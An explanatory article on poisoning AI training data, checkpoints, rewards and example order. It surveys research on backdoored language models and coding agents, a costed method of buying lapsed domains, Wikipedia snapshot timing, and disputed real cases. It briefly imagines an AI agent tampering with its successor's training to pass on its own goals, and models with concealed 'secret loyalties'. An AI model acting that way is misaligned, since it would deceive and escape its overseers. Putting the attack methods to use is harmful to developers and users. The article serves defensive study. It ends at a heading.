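# Attacks on how AI models learn: how poisoned training and updates make systems unsafe without a break-in

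## How attacking a model's training differs from breaking into a computer system

Poisoning an AI model means deliberately influencing what it learns by tampering with its training examples, feedback or updates. The attacker may want a coding assistant that writes insecure programs, a chatbot that stops refusing harmful requests when they contain a certain phrase, or a model that performs worse overall. Unlike most attacks on computers, poisoning does not require unauthorised access to a computer system, for example through stolen credentials or a software flaw. Developers collect much of their training material from the public internet, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can put material where a developer is likely to collect it and train a model on it.

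Most computer security tools look for an unauthorised login, a malicious program or an altered file. Because of how models learn, poisoning can succeed without any of these.

### How a model learns

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them without anyone setting them by hand.

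To adjust them, the training program needs a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. For a language model the usual loss on one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The program takes a batch of examples, works out how a slight change in each weight would alter the average loss, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

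*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* ∇*L*

Here *L* is the average loss on the batch, ∇*L* is the list of its slopes with respect to the weights, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times, each time with another batch.

The training loss measures only how closely a model's output matches the examples. A model that reproduces careless code exactly gets as low a loss as one that reproduces careful code exactly, and the formula doesn't account for who wrote an example or why. Everyone whose text ends up in the data therefore has a small influence on the model's weights. Usually the rest of the data outweighs any one author's influence. But if a set of examples consistently pairs a rare condition with an odd behaviour, little else in the data counteracts it, which is part of why a small number of examples can be enough to teach the model that behaviour.

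Developers train models in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates these stages with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of raw internet text. The report cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights might need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, far more than any staff could read. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

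Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token training on a much smaller set of example answers. For InstructGPT, people wrote these by hand. In preference training, the next stage, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher. Safety training, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, uses the same techniques on different examples.

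Learning can also continue after release. A developer may train the model further on newer data or users' ratings, and another company may fine-tune a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for its own purposes. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so an influence that enters early can still be present at the end.

### Two ways to corrupt a coding assistant

Suppose that an attacker wants a widely used coding assistant to write programs with security holes in them.

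The attacker could break into the developer's network, say by tricking an employee into giving up a password or by exploiting a flaw in a server, and then find the machines that run the assistant. There the attacker might alter the software around the model, such as the program that passes its answers to the user, so that it inserts flawed lines into some of them. The attacker might instead tamper with the model's weights. Crude tampering is fairly easy to spot, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting American AI systems. Weights set to zero stand out on inspection, and random noise makes the loss jump, which developers can detect by comparing it with the values they record with each checkpoint. A more capable attacker trains a corrupted version of the model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one, after which the assistant gives users flawed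 code.

In the other method, the attacker never accesses the developer's machines. The attacker opens an account on a public code-sharing site and publishes projects that contain the weakness, in the kinds of program where the attacker wants it to appear. The developer's collection software later downloads these projects along with millions of others. Filters for duplicates, spam and poor quality remove some of the attacker's projects. Training lowers the loss on the rest, as it does on all the other data, and so shifts the model's weights towards reproducing the weakness in those kinds of program. The developer tests the finished model, finds that it does well on ordinary programming tasks, and releases it.

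Publishing poisoned examples is cheaper and safer for the attacker than breaking in, but much less certain to work. In a separate essay, Banerjee calls it a "spray and pray" tactic, since the attacker cannot control whether the examples survive filtering, whether the developer selects them for training, or whether they have the intended effect. The examples also enter early in training, so post-training offers several chances to remove the behaviour they cause.

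The usual defences produce very different evidence in the two cases.

| Defence | After a break-in | After publication of poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | May show a stolen account logging in, opening unusual files and replacing the weights | Show the developer's own collection software and training jobs at their normal work |
| Malware scanner | May catch the intruder's tools, or altered software that matches a known pattern | Has no malicious program to find: the examples are text and the weights are numbers |
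| File checksum | Stops matching the recorded value as soon as someone alters the software or the weights | Matches, because the developer computed it after the model had learned from the examples |
| Software patch | Closes the flaw that let the intruder in, after which clean copies of the files undo the damage | Has no flaw to close: the developer must retrain without the examples, or try to train the behaviour out |

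Defenders may miss the evidence listed in the middle column. Skilled intruders delete logs and write new malware that scanners don't recognize. Banerjee also suspects that AI developers may be moving too fast to make even the simple comparison between a model's loss and its logged history. Still, a break-in leaves evidence that security teams can look for with methods they already have.

A model file can carry ordinary malware. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, distinguishes this malware from data poisoning. Some file formats for models can hold program code that runs when a user loads the file, and a scanner has a fair chance of finding malicious code there. A backdoor is harder to find because it is learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as everything else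 the model has learned, and it appears only when the input contains a particular condition, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues accept that scanning model files helps with some risks from suppliers, but say that finding learned vulnerabilities needs new approaches, such as studying the model's internal workings. Scanning the training data for insecure code would also reveal little, because honest programmers publish so much of it that a hit would seldom point to an attack.

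Checksums are the easiest of the four to misunderstand. A checksum, or hash, is a short string computed from the contents of a file, and with a sound method any change to the file almost certainly gives a different string. If the developer signs the checksum with a secret cryptographic key, a customer can confirm that the file came from the developer and that nobody has changed it since. But a poisoned model can have a valid signature, because the signature doesn't show whether the model learned the right thing. Cryptographers can prove that certain schemes resist attack under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences for them are trusted because they have worked in practice.

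Hashes can stop some poisoning if the publisher records them before the attacker changes the data. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the material itself, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher also release a hash of each item, so that anyone who downloads it later can tell whether it has changed. If the page was already poisoned when the publisher recorded the hash, the hash will still match. Provenance records, which trace data and models back through each step of their creation, allow checks from an earlier point, but they also miss poisoning that was present before the record began.

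Programmers write out what conventional software should do, so an investigator can compare a suspect program with the original and read the lines that differ. Banerjee and Aarne stress that a model's behaviour comes instead from patterns in its data, and that poisoned data leaves no obvious traces in the trained model. The developer of a poisoned model also usually has no clean version for comparison, because the only training run included the poison.

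### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Security specialists commonly divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI, confidentiality means keeping the weights, training data and private conversations secret, and availability means keeping the service running. Integrity means that the system has not been secretly or wrongly altered. Poisoning is mainly an attack on integrity, so a model can be poisoned even if its developer protects the weights perfectly from theft. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is the most neglected of the three. Outages cost companies money immediately, which gives them a commercial reason to maintain availability, and researchers have begun to study the theft of weights seriously.

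Banerjee and Aarne give the usual definition of AI integrity, freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, but it fits the publishing attack a little awkwardly. A developer that unknowingly trains on poisoned code chose the sources, ran the filters and started the training, so it authorised every step. The change is wrongful because someone hid its purpose. Vassilev and colleagues instead define a violation of integrity by its result, as interference that makes a system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants. An assessor using the first definition traces the history of the data and the weights, while one using the second examines what the model does. Anyone judging a model's training needs both checks, because a clean-looking history can include poisoned sources and a model with a backdoor can still behave well in tests.

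Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their purpose. *Sabotage* makes a model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. *Subversion* plants behaviour that serves the attacker. For example, a sabotaged coding assistant writes bad code for everyone, while a subverted one might write excellent code for nearly everyone but leave a security hole in one government contractor's programs.

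Sabotage is generally easier to detect, because developers measure ability all the time. But Banerjee points out that an attack might make a model perform worse in practice without lowering its scores on standard tests, and that a developer who does see a drop may struggle to find the cause. A bad training run can also make a model learn worse than expected.

Some forms of subversion are much harder to detect than others. The mildest is a political slant across all of a model's answers, which evaluators can find by asking about enough sensitive topics, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Backdoors are harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about what they call a secret loyalty, where a model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations, without needing a trigger, and conceals that it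 is doing so. They treat this as a future threat and judged, when they wrote, that models lacked the awareness and independence for it. Banerjee adds that the danger depends on two plausible but uncertain assumptions: that training can reliably instil such a disposition, and that other people would find it hard to prove it is there.

Research on poisoning has moved roughly from attacks that degrade a model to attacks that give the attacker control over its output. In the 1980s theorists asked how well a program could learn if an adversary corrupted some of its examples. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1988 that, for nearly all learning problems, no method can guarantee an error rate of *ε* unless the adversary's share of the examples stays below *ε*/(1 + *ε*), or about 9% for a target error rate of 10%. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack on a practical system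 to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 another group attacked spam filters by sending spam full of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked real messages until it was useless to its owner. Attacks in 2012 targeted support vector machines, classifiers that separate two kinds of data by drawing a boundary between them, and used mathematical optimisation to find the training points that would do most harm. These attacks all made the system worse in general. In 2017, BadNets instead created a backdoor by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels, so that the resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the class the attacker chose.

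### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

NIST's classification sorts attacks by several features, including the kind of AI system, the attacker's goal and the stage at which the attack happens. Vassilev and colleagues separate the training stage, in which a model acquires its weights, from the deployment stage, in which people use it, and they place poisoning in the training stage. They call it data poisoning when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the weights. Model poisoning doesn't require a break-in. A supplier can offer a pretrained model that it has deliberately corrupted. In federated learning, many participants each train on their own data and send updates to a central server, and one of them can send a malicious update. The classification excludes attacks on the computers that a model runs on, which existing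 cybersecurity taxonomies cover.

Attacks on a finished model include *evasion*, in which someone alters an input so that the model misjudges it, *prompt injection*, in which someone places instructions in the text that a language model reads, and attempts to extract private information. A backdoor attack involves both training and the finished model, because the attacker has to influence the training and the trigger later has to appear in an input. With a coding assistant, the attacker may choose a trigger that the intended victims' programs already contain.

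The March 2025 edition of the classification is still the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf by running programs or browsing the web, and indexes these attacks separately.

Wang and Luan's (2026) survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sorts attacks by the direction of influence between data and models rather than by stage. It groups poisoning with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety rules, because in both cases data corrupts what a model does. This scheme is good for showing how one attack can enable another. For example, poisoning can make it easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, so an attack on integrity becomes an attack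 on confidentiality. However, NIST's division by stage is more useful for judging whether training can be trusted, because a jailbreak affects the conversation in which it occurs, while poisoned weights go into every copy of the model and affect every user who encounters the trigger.

Several attacks on finished models resemble poisoning and often share its name, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text, so an instruction hidden in a web page can take effect when an assistant reads the page. With a poisoned search result, the assistant looks something up, and text from the attacker's page becomes part of the model's input. An agent may also keep a memory, which is a set of notes it adds to the input of later tasks, and a false note can mislead it for weeks. The operator can remove the cause of these attacks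 by deleting the page or the note, but deleting a poisoned example from a dataset does not fix a model that has already learned from it.

Definitions of poisoning vary. OWASP's includes tampering with embedding data, although it lists prompt injection as a separate risk. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, and many systems use them to find relevant documents. Tampering that affects the training of the model that computes the embeddings is poisoning in the strict sense, because it changes the model's weights. Merely planting a document in the collection that an assistant searches doesn't change any weights, and the remedy is to clean the collection.

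A model's behaviour may not show which kind of attack has taken place. Chatbots sometimes repeat articles from Pravda, a Russian network of about 150 websites, but Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had affected any model through its training rather than through live web search. An investigator can start by turning off search, retrieved documents and memory, then asking the same questions again. If the behaviour persists, it must come from somewhere else, and the weights are one of the likeliest sources.

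An attack on a model in use can become an attack on training when developers train on the model's output. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned page and writes a flawed program as a result, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the developer later saves that session as an example of useful work and trains the next version on it, the attack affects the new version's weights. An attack that would have ended with the session has then become poisoning. Banerjee raises a similar possibility, that models that already have a backdoor could generate poisoned data from which future models learn.

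### When intrusion and poisoning combine

An attacker can both break into a company's systems and poison its model's training, as in the imagined case from 2028 that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report. Chinese intelligence officers trick engineers at a leading AI company into giving up their credentials. They use these to study the company's data filters, then flood public repositories with code that the filters will let through. The company's next coding agent learns from this code. When the agent detects signs of American software, it introduces subtle bugs at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. The company discovers the problem nine months after the attack on its customers begins, and by then nobody can tell which of the code written during that time is safe.

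Classifying each step of such an attack makes more sense than giving the whole attack one name. Stealing the details of the filters is intrusion, which breaches confidentiality, while publishing the code is poisoning, which breaches integrity. Access logs might well expose the theft, and the company could then reset its passwords and shut the intruders out, but the poisoned code would still be in the public repositories and perhaps in the company's dataset. A developer that discovers the theft of its filters therefore has reason to recheck everything it has collected since the theft.

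Banerjee has doubts about this scenario. A backdoor that responds to American code in general would activate so often that testers would plausibly notice it before release. One triggered by an obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but would harm only programs that contain the phrase. Attackers could get around this limit by planting the phrase in programs at organisations they had already broken into, using the break-in to trigger the backdoor instead of to create it.

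A model swap also combines poisoning with a break-in. The attacker poisons a copy of the model on their own machines and needs to break in only to install it. Because the break-in comes last, regularly checking the running weights against a signed checksum should catch the swap.

Attacks by insiders are harder to classify. An engineer who prepares post-training data might slip in harmful examples out of a grudge or on behalf of a foreign government. Because the engineer is authorized to log in and edit the data, this is poisoning without intrusion, unless the engineer also enters systems that the job does not cover. The access logs will list the edit under the engineer's name among many legitimate ones, so they can help establish who made it once somebody suspects the data, but they are unlikely to raise the suspicion. It is also unsettled how American law applies to these attacks. Banerjee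 and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but as far as they know, no court has yet applied it to an employee who corrupted a model through access the employer had granted.

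## Finding out who can influence what a model learns from

Most of the people who can influence a model have no connection with its developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that anyone who publishes text online may end up contributing to a model's training data. Others contribute by labelling answers, compiling datasets or sharing weights. A developer's staff list and access logs can help identify employees who could slip harmful examples into its data, but they cover only a small part of what an assessor needs to know.

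The assessor can find the rest by working backwards from the finished model. They identify the earlier weights its training started from, the examples and scores the training used, and who could have changed those examples and scores before the training program read them. They then do the same for whatever produced those inputs, and stop at a party they have good reason to trust or at a source that nobody controls, such as the open web.

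Even in a small project, many parties can influence what a model learns. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, starts with two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, one with 4 billion weights and one with 9 billion. It fine-tunes them on recordings of a much larger Qwen model doing tasks from a collection of about 15,000, then applies reinforcement learning with further tasks and a ready-made training program. Leaving aside the deliberate attack, anyone assessing such a model would have to list the supplier of the starting weights, the larger model it was trained to imitate, the people who wrote the tasks and the maintainers of the training software.

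### The parties and their access

| Party | Access it needs | What it controls | What may filter out its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website owner or page editor | A website, or an account on a site that anyone can edit | Text, code or images that developers collect, mostly for pretraining | Filters for spam, duplicates and poor quality; the site's moderators |
| Dataset contributor | An upload account, or a contract to supply data | Some of the examples; a maintainer controls all of them | The maintainer's review; hashes, if someone recorded them before the change |
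| Annotator | A job with the developer or a labelling firm | Example answers, and choices between answers | Comparison with other annotators; test questions with known answers |
| Supplier of synthetic data | A model whose output the developer uses, or influence over what that model reads | Generated answers, and recordings of agents at work | Automated graders that keep only work of apparent quality |
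| Supplier of a checkpoint | An account on a model-sharing site | Every weight that the developer starts from | Tests before adoption; later training, if it happens to remove the behaviour |
| Customer who fine-tunes | An account with a fine-tuning service, or downloaded weights | One version of the model | The service's checks on uploaded data; separation between customers' versions |
| Insider | A job with access to training | Possibly the data, filters, rewards, example order and weights | A second person's approval; logs that the insider cannot edit |

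People with little access can still have a lot of control over a model. Someone who publishes a checkpoint needs only an account, but chooses all the weights that other people build on. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at a security company set out to plant the same backdoor in five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including one that runs on a high-end laptop. Each model needed one small fine-tuning run, and every model the researcher validated behaved the same way.

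A customer who fine-tunes a model has the same power over one version of it. That version endangers other people only if the customer shares it or builds a product on it, or if the developer later trains on its output. Annotators control much less data, but their datasets are small, so each judgement has more influence. Users have a similar influence if the developer trains on their ratings. Graders of synthetic data mostly check whether it looks good, and they can miss traits that a model passes on through seemingly unrelated text.

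Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, though they expect terrorists to manage only crude poisoning of public data. They largely discount ordinary criminals, since ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. Their list also includes a future AI agent that helps train its successor and tampers with the training to pass on its own goals. The list has no category for hobbyists and protesters, who were responsible for several of the public cases described below.

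Banerjee and Aarne also argue that outsiders can poison pretraining data but generally need inside access to poison post-training data, most of which is private. They suspect companies vet this private data less carefully as a result. The argument works for example answers written by a company's own staff, but less well for recordings of agents that browse websites and use other people's tools.

### Web datasets that change after someone has checked them

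Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could do this without guessing which parts of the web a developer would collect. They found two ways, both of which depend on a delay between two events.

The first involves datasets made of links. LAION-400M, published in 2021, lists about 408 million image addresses, each with a caption. Storing and distributing the images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user downloads them from the original websites, often months or years after the maintainers listed them. By then some owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and an attacker who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. The caption stays the same because it is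 part of the list, so an attacker looks for lapsed domains whose images have useful captions.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and found the lapsed ones that a registrar was selling. They ranked these by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for about $60 a year, or $0.0015 per image. The price per image rises once the best-value domains are taken. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%, about 204,000 images, at up to half a cent each.

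Newer lists had the same weakness. The researchers checked COYO-700M, another list of captioned images, on the day of its release in August 2022. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting it, and $1,000 would already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of the images.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded from these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although their server only returned an error message. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture as obscene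 more than 90% of the time.

The $60 estimate is the price of an attack that was possible, but the team found no sign that anyone had carried one out. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, so changed images alone could not reveal an attack. The researchers looked instead for domains that had both changed images and a new owner. They found none in LAION-400M and one in CC3M, a smaller dataset. That domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

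The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since published a hash of each image. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they saw. Turning the check on discards any replaced image, but also many harmless ones. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, since websites often resize or re-encode images. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. That may be why three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. LAION withdrew LAION-400M in December 2023 for an unrelated reason, after researchers found links to child abuse images in a larger LAION dataset.

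The second method works on pages that an attacker can control for only a few minutes. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and offers them regular snapshots instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, Wikimedia, which runs the site, took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published their progress. The researchers could therefore predict when a snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. If an attacker adds false text just before then, the snapshot keeps it permanently, even if a volunteer soon corrects the live page.

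The team studied 18 months of past edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They combined this with the error in their predictions and estimated that an attacker could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. The estimate was 8.2% for the median non-English edition, and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker far below these estimates. But an attacker who cares about one topic would need only a few articles.

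Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. If it copied the articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of them would be safe from a single badly timed edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the volunteers' corrections before release, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure would help with a false statement that the volunteers believe, or do much for general crawls of the web, which have no trusted original to compare with and no moderators to wait for.

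### Openings in the training of agents

Developers often train an agent on recordings of another agent at work, which gives attackers more places to intervene. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these places. In each case, the attacker wanted an agent that did its job normally but sent the user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The researchers tested the agents on τ-Bench, where an agent serves shop or airline customers by calling software tools, and on WebArena, where it operates websites. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

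| Where the attacker intervened | Models trained | Amount of poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data from an outside supplier | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | τ-Bench: 100 examples added to 4,000 clean ones. WebArena: 454 added to about 45,000 | 97.1% and 99.1% |
| A published checkpoint | Qwen 2.5, 3 and 7 billion weights | τ-Bench: a 50% poison rate, then up to 5,000 clean examples. WebArena: a 25% rate, then thousands of clean examples | Above 90% and 100% |
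| The environment in which a teacher agent made its recordings | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights (τ-Bench); Llama 3.1, 8 billion (WebArena) | τ-Bench: 200 of 4,000 examples. WebArena: 1,242 of about 54,000 | 100% and 91.7% |

The attack through supplied data had a sharp threshold. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of about 1%, but 100 made the attack almost certain to succeed. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones, so a developer who measured only performance would have seen no problem. Larger models were also vulnerable. With 200 poisoned examples, models with 14 and 32 billion weights responded to the trigger more than 99% of the time.

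To test the checkpoint attack, the team fine-tuned a heavily poisoned model on clean data, as a developer who downloaded it might, and the backdoor survived. An attacker who trains and publishes their own model could realistically use a poisoning rate of 25% or 50%, though someone sneaking examples into another company's dataset could not. The result is weaker evidence about whether a backdoor from light poisoning would survive.

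The third attack targets developers who record a capable model, the teacher, performing tasks and then train a smaller, cheaper student on the recordings. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a software tool's reply, without touching the dataset or any weights. The teacher follows the instructions and leaks the information, and the developer saves the session as an example for the student to imitate. On WebArena, the teacher was a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights. Other copies of that model graded the sessions and kept only those that seemed good, but more than a thousand poisoned sessions still got through.

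Because the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, Boisvert and colleagues checked whether the attack was just ordinary prompt injection. They gave the same instruction to agents not trained on the poisoned recordings, and it worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training on the recordings raised those rates to 100% and 91.7%. The attacker must still put a suspicious-looking instruction in front of the finished agent, which is harder to hide than a harmless phrase.

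Safety filters helped little. Four off-the-shelf filters each caught less than 8% of the poisoned examples in the first attack. One found 69% of the hidden web instructions, but the remainder would still have exceeded 225, the smallest number that had any effect in the earlier WebArena test.

This experiment shows that poisoning post-training data doesn't always take an insider. However, the researchers made the attack easier by choosing which pages and tools the teacher would encounter. A real attacker would have to guess which ones it would use, or control a popular one. The models are also old, and a newer teacher might ignore the hidden instructions more often.

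The consequences can be more immediate with coding agents, because an agent with permission to run commands can run flawed code before a person has a chance to notice the flaw. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an article by Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. The attacker needs no flaw in the victim's software, because the user has already given the agent the necessary permissions.

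Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had described a way to corrupt a checkpoint without any poisoned examples. An attacker could put a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could detect the unusual edits. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that the company has not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

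Website owners can influence agents too, even if the developer's post-training data is all clean. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models from scratch on data that included poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that work through a command line. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. But for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 11 billion tokens, far more than most people could publish unnoticed, though Zhang found some effect at much lower rates.

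An attacker doesn't always need access to the victim's prompts to set off a backdoor. In *Poison with Style*, the trigger is a style of writing code, so a programmer who happens to write that way activates the backdoor. The poisoned models produced one type of vulnerable code in 95% of such cases, while their scores on standard programming tests fell by less than 5%.

The assessor's list should also include people who write benchmarks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines three coding agents that repeatedly modify themselves and use benchmark scores to judge the result. The researchers wrote small benchmarks to get an agent to write vulnerable code, then checked whether its later versions also did so on neutral tasks. They conclude that the attack is feasible. Agents of this kind typically rewrite the program around a model, not its weights, so the attack doesn't poison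 the weights. But a developer who uses a public benchmark to choose between checkpoints or training datasets gives the benchmark's author some influence over the weights.

### Insiders who change the rewards or the order

An insider can change what a model learns without altering any training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers are the examples, and an insider may be able to change how they are scored. Suppose the scoring code gives 1.0 to a secure program and 0.9 to one that does the same job but has a security flaw. Training then favours the secure program. If an engineer secretly adds 0.2 to the score of any program with that flaw, the flawed program scores 1.1 and training favours it instead. A colleague who reviews the prompts will find nothing wrong with them, because the bad examples are answers the model produces during training.

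In 2019, OpenAI did something similar by accident. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. They had told their raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so overnight the model learned to write only that, fluently. The failure was obvious, but a saboteur would choose a smaller change that affected only a few kinds of answer.

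The order of the examples matters because each training step starts from where the last one ended. In a model with a single weight *w*, a loss of ½(*w* − *x*)² and a step size of 0.5, each update moves *w* halfway to the training example's value, *x*. If *w* starts at zero, training on *x* = 1 and then *x* = −1 moves it to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Reversing the order moves it to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The results have opposite signs because the last example has the most influence.

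Developers train real models in far smaller steps and shuffle the data, which evens out most of this effect. An insider who controls the shuffling can bring it back. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that reordering clean data could slow a model's learning, undo earlier progress or even plant a backdoor. Their experiments used models much smaller than today's, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a large language model.

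Hashes of the dataset cannot reveal either kind of tampering, because the dataset hasn't changed. A developer would also need to keep records of the reward code and the example order. It could require a second person to approve any change to the scoring, and it could generate the order from a recorded random number that no single engineer chooses, so that someone else can recompute it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and influence the reviews that follow, while junior engineers have direct access to training and attract less attention.

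### How strong is the evidence from real cases?

Confirming a case of poisoning would require evidence that someone planted material on purpose, that a developer trained on it, and that the model changed as a result. Live web search can produce the same output without changing the model's weights.

The best-known case involves Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 dropped its safety rules when a request referred to Pliny's work. Because the model had no internet connection at the time, Figueroa and Pliny concluded that it must have learned from Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Banerjee and Aarne repeat this as an established example of a successful backdoor.

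If the account is accurate, live search cannot explain what happened. But the model was asked to abandon its rules, so the request may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Figueroa and Pliny did not examine DeepSeek's training data or report trying the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. It is also unclear whether Pliny meant to poison DeepSeek. People publish jailbreaks so that others can use them, and the article contains no record of a plan to poison DeepSeek. It includes only a prediction, made by someone else in July 2024, that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. Training on Pliny's collection is a plausible explanation, and DeepSeek could test it by searching its data for the collection and retraining a small model without it.

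Another of Pliny's demonstrations from about the same time is easily confused with this one. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes how Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics. Both the intention and the mechanism are clear in this case. Pliny said that the attack used instructions placed online months before. The model's search tool found them and added them to the model's input, which makes this prompt injection. Some observers called it poisoned training data, but Pliny did not.

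The evidence about Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is weaker. Lakera, a security company, says one short command removed the model's safeguards, and that the "likely cause" was training on the many jailbreaks people had posted on X. But Lakera cites only a social media post, and Grok can also search X while it answers, so it may have found the jailbreaks that way. Even if training was the cause, people were probably posting the jailbreaks to share them with each other, so the data collection would have accidentally had the same effect as an attack.

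Chatbots sometimes repeat pro-Russian articles from the Pravda network, but that alone doesn't show that any model learned from them in training. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025, based on data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have hardly covered. If a user asks about an obscure rumour and only Pravda has written about it, a chatbot that searches the web will find Pravda's articles. In their small test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited sites linked to the Kremlin, mostly with a warning that the claims were disputed.

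If data voids and live search are responsible, the false claims should cluster on obscure topics and mostly disappear when the user turns search off. The evidence so far fits data voids better than training. That is only partly reassuring, because a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, and when a topic has few reliable articles, the training data also has little to counteract the false ones.

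Unlike the Grok case, Poison Fountain has a publicly stated purpose. The protest project, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers pages of subtly faulty code in the hope of damaging future models. This is evidence of an attempt, but a crawler's visit doesn't prove that the page survived filtering or entered a training run, and any damage would be hard to tell from a model's ordinary mistakes. It is also hard to tell whether a false post on Reddit's r/poison has affected a model. Reddit sells AI developers access to its content, so the post could enter training data, but a chatbot that repeats it may just have looked it up.

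## Estimating how many poisoned examples are enough

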